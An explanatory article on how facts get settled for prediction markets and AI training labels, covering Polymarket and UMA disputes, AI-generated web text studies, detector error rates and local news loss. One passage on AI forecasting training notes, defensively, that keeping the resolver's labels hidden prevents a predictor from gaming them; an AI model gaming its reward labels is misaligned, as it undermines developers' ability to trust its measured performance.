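# How to establish what happened when reference sources are degraded or full of AI-generated text

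## What settling a fact involves and why AI systems depend on it

Settling a fact means deciding whether something happened so that people or machines can act on the answer. Prediction markets do this because traders buy contracts on future events, and someone must decide which contracts pay. AI developers do it too, because they train and test their systems on claims about the real world.

The official answer to a question can differ from the public fact. By late March 2025, traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had traded about $7 million on a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contract paid out as Yes after a vote among holders of a digital token, although no qualifying agreement existed. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Announces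 Agreement to Establish United States-Ukraine Reconstruction Investment Fund* (2025) is dated 30 April, a month after the deadline.

### Basic terms

Ground truth is what actually happened, regardless of what anyone has ruled or reported. A verdict is the answer a settlement procedure gives, and resolution is the act of giving a question its final verdict. According to Liu and colleagues, the verdict on the Ukraine contract was Yes, but the ground truth was that no deal existed.

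Resolution criteria are the written rules for what counts as yes, no, too early or undecidable. They usually name a source of record, which is the publication, agency or data feed used to decide the question. The criteria for the Ukraine contract, as reproduced by the market-data site Struct, required the two countries to "agree to any deal" involving Ukrainian rare earths by 31 March 2025. An announcement was enough, and the source of record was official information from both governments.

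*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the common form of prediction market, in which a contract pays $1 if an event occurs and nothing if it does not. Traders often read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance, since anyone who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy.

Polymarket runs on a blockchain. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018) describes a blockchain as a digital ledger that many computers keep copies of, usually with no bank, company or government in charge, and that is hard to alter without detection. The ledger can record who owns how many units of a digital token, which people buy and sell much like a currency. It can also hold smart contracts, which are programs run by the network's computers that can pay out money automatically when a condition is met.

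A smart contract cannot look up outside facts, because every computer in the network has to get the same result from the same program. The ethereum.org explainer *Oracles* gives the example of a program that fetches an exchange rate from a website. Two computers might fetch different rates a moment apart, and the computers could then no longer agree on the network's records. So something outside the network, called an oracle, has to write the answer onto the ledger. The term covers any mechanism that reports outside facts to a program that cannot observe them, including a price feed, a company's staff, a vote of token holders or a language model.

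This machinery does not guarantee a true answer. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets by Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), defines the resolution step formally. Each contract C has a set of possible outcomes and a scheduled resolution time. A function res(C, t) returns no answer when t is before that time, and from then on returns one fixed outcome, which determines who gets paid. The definition requires the outcome to be final and to come from the set, but not to match what happened. Liu and colleagues note that where a token vote is final, the winning vote defines the correct answer within the system.

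A label is a verdict that developers use as the correct answer when they train or score an AI system. Machine-learning papers often call labels "ground truth", which hides the distinction between a verdict and the truth.

### Forecasting and resolution

A forecaster estimates how likely an event is, while a resolver decides whether it happened. Kota treats these as separate tasks that require different abilities. Good forecasting depends on calibration, which means that about 70% of the events a forecaster gives a 70% chance occur. If one of those events doesn't occur, that doesn't show the forecast was bad. Resolution is closer to fact-checking, because the resolver gathers evidence about a past event and applies the criteria to that evidence.

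The resolver also has to decide whether the question can be answered yet. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 votes at UMA, the project whose token holders rule on challenged Polymarket answers. In 1,792 of them (54%), the final decision was "too early", meaning that someone had proposed an answer before the criteria allowed one. The same answer might have become correct a week later. Another 823 votes ended as Yes, 640 as No and 68 as unknown.

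Scoring a forecast involves both tasks. A standard measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − a)² over all questions, where p is the forecast probability and a is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In practice, a comes from a verdict on whether the event happened. A market contract also pays on the verdict, so its price is strictly a forecast of the verdict. A trader in March 2025 who knew that no mineral deal existed, but expected the vote to go to Yes, had good reason to buy Yes.

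### Three uses in AI

The first use of settled facts is to calculate rewards in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces an answer, a program compares it with a stored correct answer, and the model receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* describes this as the usual method where developers can check answers, as in mathematics and code.

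The formula in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) only checks whether the model's answer matches the stored one, so it depends entirely on the stored answer being right. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) identifies a further weakness in all-or-nothing rewards, which is that a model does best by guessing when it is unsure.

For real events, developers can reward a probability forecast instead. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on prediction-market outcomes, which they called very noisy and delayed. A follow-up, *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), used a predictor, which received only news from before a cutoff date, and a resolver, which used later news to determine what happened. The resolver, Google's language model Gemini-2.5-Flash, set the labels for 5,120 training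 questions. For a label y of 1 or 0 and a forecast p, the reward was y·log(p) + (1 − y)·log(1 − p). On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training improved the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179.

Under this rule, a wrong label can heavily penalize a good forecast. Suppose the predictor gives a 95% chance to an event that did happen. With the right label, the reward is log(0.95), about −0.05. With the wrong one, it is log(0.05), about −3, and training pushes the model away from a good forecast. If such errors are rare and random, they mostly make the model less confident than it should be. Consistent errors are worse, because the average reward is highest when the forecast matches the chance of a Yes label. A resolver that consistently counted announced deals as signed would train the predictor to do the same. Turtel and colleagues point out that their resolver never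 sees the predictor's answers, so its mistakes add noise but don't let the predictor game the labels. This doesn't prevent the resolver from making consistent errors, and they give no error rate for it.

Evaluations of AI systems also use settled facts as the answer key. Kota tested language models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, and scored them against Kalshi's own rulings, so "accuracy" means agreement with Kalshi. The best combination of models scored 83.43% and the best single model 82.42%, a difference of about 12 questions. A dozen wrong rulings that all favored the same side could create or erase that difference.

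Developers who distrust outcomes as a training reward still need them to test their models. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, argue that outcomes arrive slowly and that a lucky guess earns as much as sound reasoning. They therefore trained their model on another model's grades for its research and reasoning, without showing the grader the outcome. But they tested it by scoring its forecasts against resolved questions, including 126 from Polymarket. On those, its Brier score was 0.147 and the next-best rival's was 0.153 (lower is better). Changing one question's label from Yes to No raises a forecaster's average score by (2p − 1)/126, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to Yes. That is about 0.006 for a forecast of 90% and zero for a forecast of 50%. If one system had forecast 90% and the other 50%, a single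 wrong label would shift the gap between them by about as much as the whole lead. Such an error could rank the systems wrongly and perhaps lead developers to build on the weaker method.

The remaining use is checking a fact before acting on it. An AI agent, meaning a system that takes steps such as sending payments or publishing notices, may have instructions to release money once two parties have signed an agreement, so it has to settle whether they have signed. A mistaken Yes sends money that may be impossible to recover, and a mistaken No delays a payment that was due. Correct answers to thousands of other questions do not reduce the harm from that error, though they might in training. Unlike a market that must eventually pay someone, the agent can often wait or ask a person. Rahman and colleagues describe AI oracles that work in a similar way, searching for evidence and reporting whether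 a question can yet be resolved. They also warn of feedback loops if AI systems write the news, trade on it and settle markets by it. An agent that publishes the result of a mistaken check adds a false report that other agents may find.

### Where errors enter

A wrong verdict can start in any of four places:

- The question is unclear. Polymarket traders fought over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had worn a "suit" when he appeared in a jacket with patch pockets and matching trousers.
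- The source is wrong. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that traders moved the price of Bitcoin just as short-lived contracts on it were settling, so that an honest price feed would have passed on a manipulated figure.
- The evidence gathered is poor. Before HBO aired a 2024 documentary on the identity of Bitcoin's inventor, fake end credits and a fake internal email circulated online, and a careless search could have turned up both.
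- The decider is mistaken or interested. Liu and colleagues describe how someone could buy nearly worthless contracts on the losing side and then swing the vote to make them pay in full.

A question can be hard to settle because its wording is unclear or because the facts are hidden. Everyone could see Zelensky's jacket, but people disagreed about whether it counted as a "suit". Rahman and colleagues also discuss a market on whether a US strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility, which they classify as having "no ground truth". A ground truth probably did exist, as the term is used here, but the two governments gave conflicting accounts and no neutral party could visit the site. More evidence might have settled the Iranian question, but it would have done little to settle whether the jacket was a suit. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions from their voting scheme because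 it makes no sense to penalize voters for missing a correct answer that doesn't exist.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Liu and colleagues present the Ukraine contract as a failure of the deciding stage, and the public record supports them on the signature. CBS News' *U.S. and Ukraine sign minerals deal, Treasury Department announces* reports that Ukraine's economy minister confirmed the signing only when the Treasury announced the deal. But the criteria required the countries to "agree", not to sign. Zelensky had traveled to Washington in February to sign a deal, and the plan collapsed after an argument in the Oval Office. A voter could argue, not very convincingly, that the two sides had agreed by then. In the follow-up contract, which Struct also reproduces, the wording became "enact or sign". That change rules out the argument about wording, but it would not stop someone who had bet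 on the wrong outcome from voting for it.

### How far market disputes can serve as evidence

Market disputes are useful for studying how facts are settled because so much of the record is public. Rahman and colleagues explain that on blockchain-based markets, researchers can recover the timestamped dispute trail and the final outcome from the ledger. Researchers can also see how much money was at stake, so they can estimate the financial incentive to lie about a particular fact, which is possible in few other fields. Liu and colleagues compared the open interest (the total value of unsettled positions) in 3,029 challenged Polymarket contracts with the tokens that UMA voters had committed at the time. They estimated that for 24 contracts, a successful manipulation would have been worth more than the tokens needed to control the vote.

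However, the record is not a fair sample of all questions. According to Kota, people dispute only about 1.5% of the answers proposed to UMA. The disputed cases show how procedures work under strain, but they cannot by themselves give the error rate for ordinary questions, because some wrong answers may have gone through unchallenged.

The comparison with AI labeling is weaker still, because nobody bets on most labels. Nobody lost money if Gemini misjudged one of the 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label*, so nobody had a financial reason to bribe the resolver or to check it. Errors in such labels are more likely to come from vague questions and thin evidence than from corruption, and they can go unnoticed for longer. Developers can also discard doubtful questions, as Turtel and colleagues did when their resolver lacked confidence, whereas a market has to pay somebody. Discarding them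 makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the remaining questions easier than the ones an agent will meet. Traders had reason to contest the labels that developers take from prediction markets, and some may also have had reason to corrupt them.

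## Checking the condition of the sources

A question about an event can be answered reliably only if someone recorded the event and the record still exists. Language models now write a large share of new web articles, which makes genuine records harder to identify. Newsrooms have closed and some official publications have stopped, so some facts may have no surviving record. These problems affect some kinds of facts more than others. The only reporter who attended a county council's meetings may be gone, while a central bank still publishes its interest rate.

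### AI-generated text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl taken between January 2019 and August 2026. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that also supplies much of the text used to train language models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, their paper, estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or revised. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

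*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive but covered only pages in English. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, over a third did. The second figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. Pew estimates that these make up 10% to 15% of the total and does not consider them a random subset.

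The marketing agency Graphite counted only articles and listicles. It ran 55,400 English-language pages through three detectors and classed a page as AI-generated if most of its text was, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). The AI share of new articles reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two years, and has stayed near half since early 2025. In 2022 the European police agency Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), but all of these measurements are far lower.

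Graphite's 50% and the 24% from Visokay and colleagues can both be right, because Graphite's figure covers new articles and the 24% covers everything in the archive, including old pages and shop listings. The gap between Visokay and colleagues and Pew is harder to explain, because both teams used the Open Pangram detector on the same archive. For English pages alone, Visokay and colleagues estimate 32.8%, over three times Pew's figure.

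The two teams do agree on where AI text is most common:

| Type of site | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2021 | Bestvater and colleagues, first half of 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The Pew columns give the raw share of pages the detector flagged, and the last column gives an estimate corrected for detector errors. Pew's 2026 figure for .gov comes from about five flagged pages out of 669, too few to show whether AI text on government sites has grown.

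Visokay and colleagues also ranked sites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. In the most central group, which includes the Internet Archive, the European Union and the Financial Times, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central group, mostly small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, 27.5% did. Someone checking a fact about a small town or a minor company will often depend on sites like these.

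### How detectors produce these figures

Detectors use a text's style to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote it. Pangram trains its models on labeled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since AI-generated text tends to be more predictable. Each produces a score, and researchers choose the threshold at which a page counts as AI-generated.

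Two kinds of error then distort the count. Let s be the share of AI pages that the detector catches, q the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, and π the true share of AI pages. The share it flags is f = πs + (1 − π)q, and rearranging gives

π = (f − q) / (s − q).

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from before ChatGPT existed. Nearly all of those flags must have been false, so the false-positive rate, q, is about 0.01. Visokay and colleagues found that Open Pangram caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text in a standard test. If 10% of pages are flagged (f = 0.10), the corrected share of AI-generated pages is (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or about 13%.

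Even after that correction, Pew's figure is far below 32.8%, most likely because the teams set the detector differently. Visokay and colleagues found false positives on 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew, which suggests that they counted more of the lightly edited text as AI. They also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters. A figure for "AI-generated" text therefore means little unless readers know how much editing counts.

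A detector's false-positive rate can also differ between test data and real pages. Visokay and colleagues set their detector's threshold to wrongly flag 1% of human text in a test collection. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages (English and another language). The false flags clustered on particular sites, perhaps because the detector reacted to page templates. Without correction, the results would have shown widespread AI text on bilingual pages years too early. The corrected estimate for bilingual pages in August 2026 was 20.2%, which is lower than the 28.5% false-positive rate.

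A detector that estimates the share of AI pages in a collection reasonably well can be nearly useless for judging a single page. If a detector catches 72% of AI pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of human ones, then in a set of 1,000 government pages, 58 of which contain AI text, it will flag about 42 pages correctly and about 42 wrongly. Half of its flags will be wrong. Commercial detectors can do much better: Pangram 4, a paid product from the same developer, flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022. But a flag still doesn't prove that AI wrote the text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

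### Newspapers, Wikipedia and AI-run news sites

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) looked for AI-generated text in newspapers, which people are more likely to use as evidence than much of the web. They ran 186,507 articles, published online by 1,528 American newspapers between June and September 2025, through the AI-text detector Pangram. Pangram classed 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and about 4% as mixed, or 9.1% in total.

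The rate varied a great deal:

- At papers with a circulation above 100,000 it was 1.7%, and at smaller papers it was 9.3%.
- It was 27.7% for weather, 5.2% for crime and law, and 4.3% for conflict and war.
- It was 8.0% for articles in English and 31.0% for articles in other languages, mostly Spanish.
- Two newspaper owners, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, had rates over 15%, while Hearst's was under 1%.

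Readers could rarely tell. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers read, only seven disclosed any use of AI.

False positives probably explain little of the 9.1%. An outside test cited by Russell and colleagues found that Pangram wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, about 150 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles would be false positives. Some of these researchers work for Pangram Labs, which makes the detector, so the comparison with a rival product, GPTZero, is useful. GPTZero gave the same label to 98.4% of the articles Pangram labeled human and 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. If those rates held for the whole collection, GPTZero would also give a total near 9%, but it would label many individual articles differently.

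The errors in these articles matter more than who or what wrote them. Russell and colleagues report that 41% of the articles labeled AI-generated contained hallucinations, which are claims the language model made up. Articles labeled AI-generated were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinations than articles labeled human.

Wikipedia has a related problem with citations. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), by Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, reports that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles, about 6%, and that roughly half of the organization's staff spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing them. Most of the flagged articles cited real and relevant sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that staff opened the cited source and did not find the information there. In most flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Such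 a sentence may still be correct, but the citation gives no reason to believe it, so a resolver who uses Wikipedia has to open the source and find the claim.

People in Wiki Education's own programs wrote these articles, so the 6% does not describe Wikipedia as a whole. But Princeton researchers studied a broader sample of some 3,000 English articles from August 2024 and estimated that editors had used AI to create about 5% of them.

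English Wikipedia's volunteers have since tightened their rules. In August 2025 they allowed editors to nominate suspected AI articles for quick deletion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that on 20 March 2026 they prohibited the use of language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions. The previous guideline had barred only generating new articles from scratch, according to Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may still accept a model's suggestions on their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content. The rule does not remove older AI text, and volunteers can enforce it only where they notice a violation. Wiki Education treats a detector's flag as a reason to check the text, not as proof that AI wrote it, which is a sensible approach (*Generative AI and Wikipedia*,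 2026).

Other sites publish AI-generated news that nobody checks. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, calls a site an AI content farm if it gets a substantial part of its content from AI, publishes it without significant human oversight and meets certain other criteria. Leftover chatbot error messages in articles are one sign. In March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) counted more than 3,000 such sites. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* reports that Pangram's software flags candidates and analysts then remove the false positives. It also reports that the count had doubled within a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Some of that growth may come from better detection, and NewsGuard was launching a paid live data feed of such sites when it announced the figure. The count also doesn't measure how many people read the sites.

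### Fewer reporters and missing records

Some reporting no longer happens, and removing every AI-generated page would not bring it back. Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026), which draws on an annual count by Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, reports that 170 newspapers closed in the United States between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. About 5,400 newspapers remain, down 40% from nearly 9,000 in 2004. The number of counties with no locally based source of news rose by 26 to 238, the largest one-year rise in at least five years.

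Surviving papers also have smaller staffs. Newspaper jobs fell by 8% in 2025, according to reportearth's *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, and The Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists in early 2026. Rebuild Local News' *Local Journalist Index* (2026) puts the national average at the equivalent of 7.8 local journalists per 100,000 people, down from about 40 in 2002. New outlets have made up for some of the loss. The Medill researchers counted about 300 that opened in the past five years, most of them digital.

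The closures left a 130-mile stretch of southern Illinois, across five counties, with essentially no local journalism. A regional daily in the city of Marion has three news reporters to cover an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. If no one reports a large fire in those five counties, that is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, though it would be good evidence in a city with several newsrooms. If a question resolves No unless someone reports the event, some questions about events that happened will wrongly resolve No. Because the errors all go in that direction, a forecasting model trained on them would underestimate how much happens in such places.

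Where only one newsroom remains, no other newsroom can confirm or contradict its reports. Medill Local News Initiative (2025) counted 1,524 counties with a single remaining news source. Cities have lost competing newsrooms too. Local News Initiative's *Consolidation City* (2026) describes how mergers between local television companies are shrinking newsrooms in Indianapolis, which around 2000 had four viable television newsrooms and two in print. If merged stations share a newsroom, the same report on two channels counts as one source.

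Official sources can fail as well. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics did not survey consumer prices for October and could not collect the data later, so it published no overall inflation figure for that month. There was still a true figure, but a question that named the Bureau as its source of record had no official answer. The gap also affects later questions, because the 12-month inflation rate for October 2026 would normally be calculated from the October 2025 figure.

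In February 2026 the CIA stopped publishing *The World Factbook*, a free reference with basic figures on every country. Many of its figures came from other publishers, so people can often still get them there. The greater risk is that people or AI systems will quote old copies as current.

Web pages change, but the Internet Archive keeps dated copies, which can show what an article or a government page said on the day of a deadline. Some publishers, including The New York Times, have blocked the Archive's crawler, partly because they worry that AI companies will take articles from the Archive. If one of these publishers edits or deletes an article, outsiders may have no way to check the earlier version. Anyone who expects to need a page should save a copy when the question opens.

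### Reasons for less alarm

Generated text can be accurate. A model may correctly turn a weather service's data into a paragraph, and a person may have checked the result. DrWeb (2026), in *New Research*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Dolezal and colleagues, who found no statistically significant evidence that more AI text on the internet lowers factual accuracy. This does not prove there is no effect, but it is compatible with the errors that Russell and colleagues found in newspapers. Dolezal and colleagues looked for a change across the whole web, where human writing was never especially reliable, while Russell and colleagues compared articles within a profession that is supposed to check its facts.

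Much generated text also has few readers. Graphite's 2025 study of 65,000 web articles found that humans had written 86% of top Google results and 82% of the articles chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. The AI shares of 14% and 18% are probably overestimates. TechRadar's *The internet is now mostly written by machines, study finds* gives the detector's false positive rate as 4.2% and its false negative rate as 0.6%. If those rates apply to the search results and chatbot citations too, the formula above reduces the AI shares to about 10% and 14%.

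Search engines may therefore protect users from much generated text, but Graphite's figures don't prove it. Search results include pages from before 2022, so even a ranking that ignored authorship would contain a smaller share of AI pages than a sample of new articles. The protection is probably weakest for obscure facts, because there may be only three established pages about a school board in a county without a newspaper, compared with thousands about a presidential election.

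### Why the number of articles misleads

Ten articles saying that a factory has closed are strong evidence if ten reporters checked, but they amount to one report if nine were rewritten from the tenth. Such copying is normal in the news business. Russell and colleagues note that Advance Publications often runs the same articles on its sites in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Alabama. Language models make copies harder to spot because they can reword a story completely, and an AI search agent that simply counts results will treat the copies as confirmation.

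Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, which is averaging measurements whose errors are related. Suppose there are n measurements, each with error variance σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two is r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent measurements has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative:

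m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For ten articles with an error correlation of 0.8, m is 10/(1 + 7.2), or about 1.2. Adding more articles hardly helps, because m cannot exceed 1/r, which is 1.25 here. Two articles with a correlation of 0.1 give an m of about 1.8, which is more than any number of the near-copies can give.

The formula comes from averaging measurements and is only an illustration here. A news report usually makes a yes-or-no claim, not a measurement, and nobody knows r for a given set of articles. Researchers can measure r where they already know the right answers. When Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on AI-generated text, they found a correlation of 0.43 between the misses of Pangram 4 and Open Pangram, so by the formula the two count as about 1.4 independent detectors. Open Pangram and Binoculars, which work differently, had a correlation of 0.27 and count as about 1.6. The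 researchers left Pangram 4 out of their main estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

Researchers can trace each news article back to whoever first saw the event or obtained the document. Finding identical quotations, the same news-agency credit or the same unusual mistake in several articles suggests a common origin.

### A checklist by type of fact

- **Official figure:** Confirm that the agency collected data for the period in question and still publishes the series. Save a dated copy. If the agency skipped the period, an estimate from a news article does not replace the missing figure.
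- **Local event:** Find out which newsrooms cover the place and whether they are still publishing. If there are none, look for court, police or council records, and don't treat silence as a No.
- **War report:** Ask who could reach the site and who controls access to it. Dozens of articles may rest on one army's statement. Russell and colleagues found relatively little AI text in war coverage, so a shared or interested origin is probably the bigger danger.
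- **Corporate act:** Start with a regulatory filing, a court record or a statement from the other party to the deal. A company's press release is good evidence that it announced something, but weaker evidence that it did it. If the only report comes from an unfamiliar news site, find its source before relying on it.

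## Writing a question that evidence can settle

Even complete and accurate records cannot settle a question whose wording allows two answers. The writer of a question chooses what counts as the event, when it has to happen and which evidence is acceptable. If the writer leaves any of these open, someone else will have to choose later, probably after learning what happened and possibly with money at stake.

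### The parts of a question

According to Polymarket's *Resolution*, a page in the company's documentation, the rules of every market specify a source, an end date and the treatment of edge cases. In practice a writer needs to settle eight things:

| Part | What to write down | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The act that counts, in terms an outsider could check | People who agree on the facts argue over a word |
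| Threshold | The smallest amount that counts, and how to round | A near miss, such as inflation of 2.95% that an agency publishes as 3.0% |
| Time window | The start, the end, and whether the event or its announcement must fall inside | An event happens before the deadline and becomes public after it |
| Time zone | The clock that governs the deadline | One event falls on two different dates |
| Source of record | The publication, agency or data feed that decides | Each side relies on the report it prefers |
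| Fallback source | What to use if the main source publishes nothing | The question has no official answer |
| Earliest answer | The first moment at which anyone may answer | Someone answers before the result is final |
| Partial, late and undecidable outcomes | What to do about half-finished acts, revised figures and facts nobody can confirm | Someone invents a rule after seeing the outcome |

A question usually needs separate earliest resolution times for Yes and No. A resolver can answer Yes as soon as the source confirms the event, even if the deadline is months away. To answer No, the resolver has to wait until the deadline has passed and late reports have had time to arrive.

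Questions that the evidence can't settle need their own outcome, because otherwise they tend to resolve as No. Polymarket has a rare "unknown" result that pays 50 cents on every share, whichever side the holder bet on. This divides the money, but 0.5 is a poor label for AI training because it would reward a model for forecasting 50% on an event that either happened or didn't.

A simple way to test a question before publishing it is to invent ten ways the event might unfold, including edge cases, and have two people independently apply the question's rules to each. Wherever their answers differ, the rules need another sentence to clarify how that case should be resolved.

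### Most votes end as "too early"

More than half of the UMA votes that Liu and colleagues classified ended as "too early", so most disputes that reached a vote were about when someone had answered. Liu and colleagues consider these cases benign because a premature answer is not in itself a sign of manipulation.

A NASCAR race in July 2025 led to such a dispute even though nobody doubted the result. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports that Denny Hamlin crossed the line first at 6:58 p.m. A minute later, a trader proposed answers for all 40 driver contracts and posted a bond of $750 on each, or $30,000 in total. NASCAR confirmed Hamlin's win at 8:26 p.m., after inspecting the cars. At 8:27 p.m., other users challenged all 40 answers because the trader had not waited for the inspection. UMA's voters unanimously ruled "too early", and the trader lost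 roughly $30,000 on a market worth about $10,000.

The ruling is defensible because a failed inspection could have changed the winner, but the dispute didn't correct any error. Without it, the answers would have become final when Polymarket's two-hour challenge period ended at about 8:59 p.m., half an hour after NASCAR confirmed them. The challengers also had a financial reason to object, since a successful challenger gets half of the losing bond under Polymarket's rules. UMA's guidance was for proposers to use an authoritative public source, and NASCAR's leaderboard already showed Hamlin as the winner without a caveat. A rule that nobody could answer until NASCAR had completed its inspection would have removed the ambiguity.

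The share of "too early" votes does not measure bad wording. Polymarket pays a reward for a correct proposal, so people have a reason to answer early even when the rules are clear. A single event can also produce many disputes, as the NASCAR race did. But some votes that ended as Yes or No were also about timing, including the one on Strategy's bitcoin sale described below.

### Zelensky's suit

The suit contract asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky would appear publicly in a "suit" between 22 May and 30 June 2025. It drew over $200 million in trading, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). Zelensky attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Proposers submitted both Yes and No, challengers disputed both, and UMA's token holders finally ruled No.

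The best argument for Yes is that words in a contract should have their ordinary meaning. Many people would call a jacket and trousers worn to a summit a suit, and traders who bought Yes could reasonably expect voters to do the same. The No side argued that the outfit lacked traditional elements of a suit, such as a tie or a matching set. It could add that the question was interesting only because Zelensky had avoided formal dress since the start of the war, so an outfit halfway between military and formal wear should not count.

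Traders who lost accused UMA of centralized control and subjective judgment. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected claims that anyone had manipulated the vote. The question's wording let voters defend either answer, whatever their motives were.

The writer could have listed the features of a suit, such as a jacket and trousers made of the same cloth, with or without a tie. A list is easy to apply but may exclude something that nearly everyone calls a suit. The writer could also have counted how many of a named set of news agencies called the outfit a suit in their own words. That follows ordinary usage, but journalists who know about the contract may choose their words with it in mind, and some may have bet on it.

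### Strategy's bitcoin sale

The disagreement in the next case was about dates, since everyone understood the event. Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, is a company that holds a very large amount of bitcoin. Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether the company would sell any by various deadlines, including 31 May 2026. Under the rules, as Struct reproduces them, a contract resolved to Yes if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title, and to No otherwise. The primary source was information from the company and on-chain data (the public record of bitcoin transfers), but voters could also use a consensus of credible reporting.

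On 1 June, Strategy (2026) announced in a Form 8-K filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it had sold 32 bitcoins for $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. Yes shares jumped from about 10 cents to about 80, according to Galaxy (2026), a digital-asset firm that held Yes shares. At 1 p.m. New York time, Polymarket wrote in a new note on the market page that no source had confirmed a sale within the timeframe and that "confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify", as quoted in The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Yes shares fell below one cent within seconds.

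Challengers disputed two proposals to resolve the market as No, which sent the question to a token vote. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that about 98.6% of the voting power backed No on 3 June. LeoDex's *Polymarket splits Strategy bitcoin contracts on May vs. June disclosure timing* reports that the four largest No voters had more than 25 times the voting weight of the entire Yes side. The largest, the wallet borntoolate.eth, cast 3.11 million votes, and UMA contributor Kevin Chan cast 1.53 million. LeoDex does not report whether these voters had bet on the outcome. The losers on the Yes side included Galaxy and a trader known as willo2, who claimed to have lost $500,000 after buying on 1 June.

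The best argument for No is that a market needs a cutoff for evidence as well as for events. At midnight on 31 May, none of the named sources showed a sale, so anyone applying the rules then would have answered No. Without an evidence cutoff, a contract could stay open indefinitely in case a company later admitted to something.

The text of the rules favored the Yes side, because it required a sale by the deadline and did not mention disclosure. The primary source was the company's own information, which put the sale within the window. In The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026), willo2 also argues that if confirmation had to arrive by 31 May, Polymarket should have closed the market then, but trading continued on 1 June.

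Yes is the better reading. A question needs a cutoff, but its writer can provide one by setting a date for the final answer a few weeks after the deadline, without changing which sales count. The ground truth was that Strategy sold bitcoin by 31 May, and the verdict was that it did not.

The contracts for 30 June and 31 December resolved Yes without a dispute. LeoDex attributes the June result to the disclosure in June, but a sale in May is also a sale by 30 June, so that contract would have resolved Yes under either reading. Together, the May and June verdicts imply that Strategy first sold in June, so a developer who used both as labels would teach a model the wrong date.

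On 3 July, William Wood and Thomas Bush, who held Yes shares, sued Polymarket, its chief executive Shayne Coplan and others in New York. They allege breach of contract and deceptive practices, and want the $1 per share that a Yes resolution would have paid. The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports their central claim that Polymarket retroactively required confirmation by the deadline.

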